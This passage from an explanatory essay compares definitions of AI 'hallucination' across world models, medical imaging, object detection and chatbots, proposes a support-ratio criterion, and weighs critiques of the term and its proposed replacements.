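In robotics, "world model" instead means a learned simulator that predicts what a camera would show after a robot or a game character takes an action. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained one on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot movements and arcade games. An encoder compresses each picture into a set of numbers, a second network predicts the next set, and a decoder turns the prediction back into a picture.

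Hansen and Wang count a failure at any of these stages as a hallucination if the output is "fluent and visually plausible, yet decoupled from reality". They found three kinds. The encoder and decoder can redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data. The predictor can ignore the action, so that moving left and moving right produce much the same video. Longer predictions can include impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

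Requiring plausibility makes this definition more selective than the other two. It covers false blood vessels and convincing but wrong protein structures, whether or not the model produces them by sampling. It excludes AlphaFold 2's "barbed wire", which no biologist would mistake for a real structure. It also covers healthy-looking tissue that software has substituted for a lesion. It hardly applies to a single label such as "horse", because the word looks equally plausible whether it is right or wrong.

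The ignored actions fit awkwardly under one definition, because failing to use part of the input is different from inventing a wall. A video of a character moving left may look accurate on its own, and is wrong only if the command was to move right. Hansen and Wang test whether a model ignores actions by shuffling them and checking whether the prediction gets worse.

They attribute all three kinds to gaps in the training data, and the evidence for this is fairly good within their simulator. One of their warning signs is disagreement between predictions from different random starting points, which can also expose a false protein structure. In a test on about 9,000 short sequences that they had kept out of training, this sign and two others tended to be stronger where predictions were less accurate. They used the signs to choose what to record next, and adapted the model to new tasks with as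 few as 50 recorded attempts each.

But the definition covers more cases than this explanation. Training on more scans can't enable the two-pixel scanner to identify which patient has the tumour, and the detectors that reported saddles on bicycles that had none had already trained on such bicycles. Systems can therefore make the same kind of plausible error for different reasons.

### A narrow definition

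A narrower definition would count an output as a hallucination only if it contains specific, false content that the input does not support and that the model itself introduced. The last condition separates this definition from fabrication by excluding content that came from a faulty map, sensor or record. Rathkopf's definition has a similar condition but, unlike this one, requires the model to sample.

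The definition covers the invented court case, the false vessel, the false protein structures and the missing saddle. In each, the model supplied a detail mainly from its prior. The definition leaves out the blurred typhoon, the giant fly and the wrong labels.

Its hardest term is "support". One way to make it precise is to compare how likely the input would be with and without the content:

support = P(input | content is real) / P(input | content is not real)

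The input favours the content if the ratio is above 1 and counts against the content if the ratio is below 1. A reading of 10 from the two-pixel scanner is equally likely with the tumour, (9, 1), and without it, (5, 5), so the ratio is 1 and the reading supports neither image. A bare seat post in plain view would be very unlikely if the saddle were there, so the ratio for the saddle is far below 1.

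The ratio also helps separate hallucinations from ordinary false positives. In the earlier example of a school gun detector, the software flags every real gun and one harmless object in a million. A flagged image therefore supports "gun" by a ratio of a million to one, yet 700 of every 701 alerts are false because guns are so rare. These false positives are not hallucinations, because the evidence did favour a gun each time.

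Support is a matter of degree, though. A wooded scene makes a bird slightly more likely, but it is poor evidence that there is a bird in a particular patch of leaves. Any definition that depends on support needs a threshold, and people will disagree about where to set it.

When a model mistakes a chalk drawing on flat pavement for a real pit, whether the error is a hallucination can depend on which photograph the model receives. Suppose one in a thousand real pits would produce a particular close-up, but only one in a million stretches of flat pavement would. A real pit is then 1,000 times as likely as flat pavement to produce that close-up, so the image supports the false pit, and "illusion" is the right word. If a wider photograph shows a woman who appears to stand in mid-air over the pit, that support largely disappears. The same model could predict the same pit from both photographs and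 hallucinate only with the second.

Mislabelled objects are easier to handle when the output is only a label. An elephant labelled "horse" is a misclassification. But if a captioning model describes the elephant as "a brown horse wearing a saddle" when there is no saddle, the caption contains both a misclassification and a hallucination. A box that a detector draws around an empty patch of leaves is also a hallucination, because it puts an object in a definite place.

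An erased lesion counts as a hallucination under the definition if a false structure fills the gap but not if featureless grey does, even though the two errors matter equally to the patient. Xia and colleagues found the same disagreement in research on medical images, where some studies count only added tissue and others also count removed structures. The studies also differ on whether a hallucination must look realistic and whether only AI can produce one.

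A hospital often can't find out whether a structure is false, because there is no complete scan to compare it with. For such cases, Xia and colleagues add an alternative definition that covers structures "not supported by the measurement". The alternative is easier to apply, but it changes the meaning. If the two-pixel scanner's software returned (9, 1) for a patient who really had the tumour, the tumour would count as a hallucination. It would be clearer to call such structures "unsupported" until someone has checked them.

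The narrow definition also needs an adjustment for chatbots. The question "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" doesn't support any date, including the right one, so if a chatbot answers from memory, the support has to come from its training data. But then a popular myth repeated from that data is not a hallucination, though it misleads the reader just as much as an invented date. The OpenAI theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the training data contain no falsehoods.

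### Should people stop using the word?

Some critics would drop "hallucination" however researchers define it. Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a humanities computing centre, argue that it is imprecise and could stigmatise people who hallucinate. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they asked GPT-3.5 for advice on alternatives and suggest terms such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization". Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (*A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, 2023) share the concern about stigma and prefer "AI misinformation".

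The concern about stigma is reasonable, since "hallucination" describes a symptom that many people live with. The replacements suit text better than other outputs. "Hasty generalization" describes the elephant's label fairly well, but it doesn't fit a false blood vessel, which isn't an argument, and calling the vessel "misinformation" would be confusing.

Another objection is that the comparison with human hallucination is false. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience and that language models have no such experiences. They prefer "confabulation", which refers to false memories rather than false perceptions, though they admit the word is less familiar and less evocative. Changing the term doesn't remove the problem of stigma, because confabulation is also a symptom. They list dementia, schizophrenia and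 brain injury among its causes.

"Confabulation" also has more than one meaning. NIST uses it for false output from generative AI in general. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, limit it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets and answers correctly only some of the time. A model that confidently repeats the same myth every time is confabulating by NIST's definition but not by theirs.

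Hicks and Humphries (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, propose replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument, contrasts chatbots with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth's eyes usually show him the world correctly and have failed him this once. ChatGPT, the article argues, never tries to represent the world, so it is bullshitting even when its statements are true.

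For that reason, "bullshit" can't replace "hallucination" as the name of an error. If a model answers 80 questions and gets 60 right, all 80 answers are bullshit, so anyone counting the 20 wrong ones still needs another word.

The argument is also weaker for systems that don't produce text. A program that reconstructs MRI scans starts with measurements of a real patient and penalises images that don't fit them. Like human perception, it usually represents the world fairly well but sometimes adds something that isn't there. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* partly defends the comparison with human hallucination. According to one theory of the brain, people hallucinate when their expectations outweigh weak evidence from their senses. The speech recogniser Whisper does something similar when the audio is poor and it writes words that the recording doesn't support. The resemblance is in how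 the error arises, so it doesn't require the software to experience anything.

Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, also argues that the word makes a predictable engineering fault seem like a human quirk and lets companies avoid blame. The Scientific American article makes a similar argument. Neither presents evidence that the word has this effect, and companies can excuse themselves in plainer terms too. Omnilert, for example, called the Kenwood alert a "false positive" and said that its system had worked as intended.

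Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three metaphors and ask what would be lost by simply saying "mistake." For many chatbot errors, very little would be lost. But "mistake" covers both an out-of-date population figure and a court case that never existed, and a lawyer might want to know which kind a program tends to make. "Fabrication" distinguishes the invented case from the outdated figure without naming a symptom, though NIST reports complaints that it, too, makes software sound human.

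Liu and colleagues reply that "hallucination" is "now entrenched" and that banning it would be unrealistic. That is a good reason to keep the word for text, where a replacement would make years of research harder to search and compare, but a poor reason to extend it to fields that already have established terms. Security companies have counted false positives for years, and drivers and journalists already speak of phantom braking. "Hallucination" is newer in those fields, and people who adopt it have to explain which of its meanings they intend.
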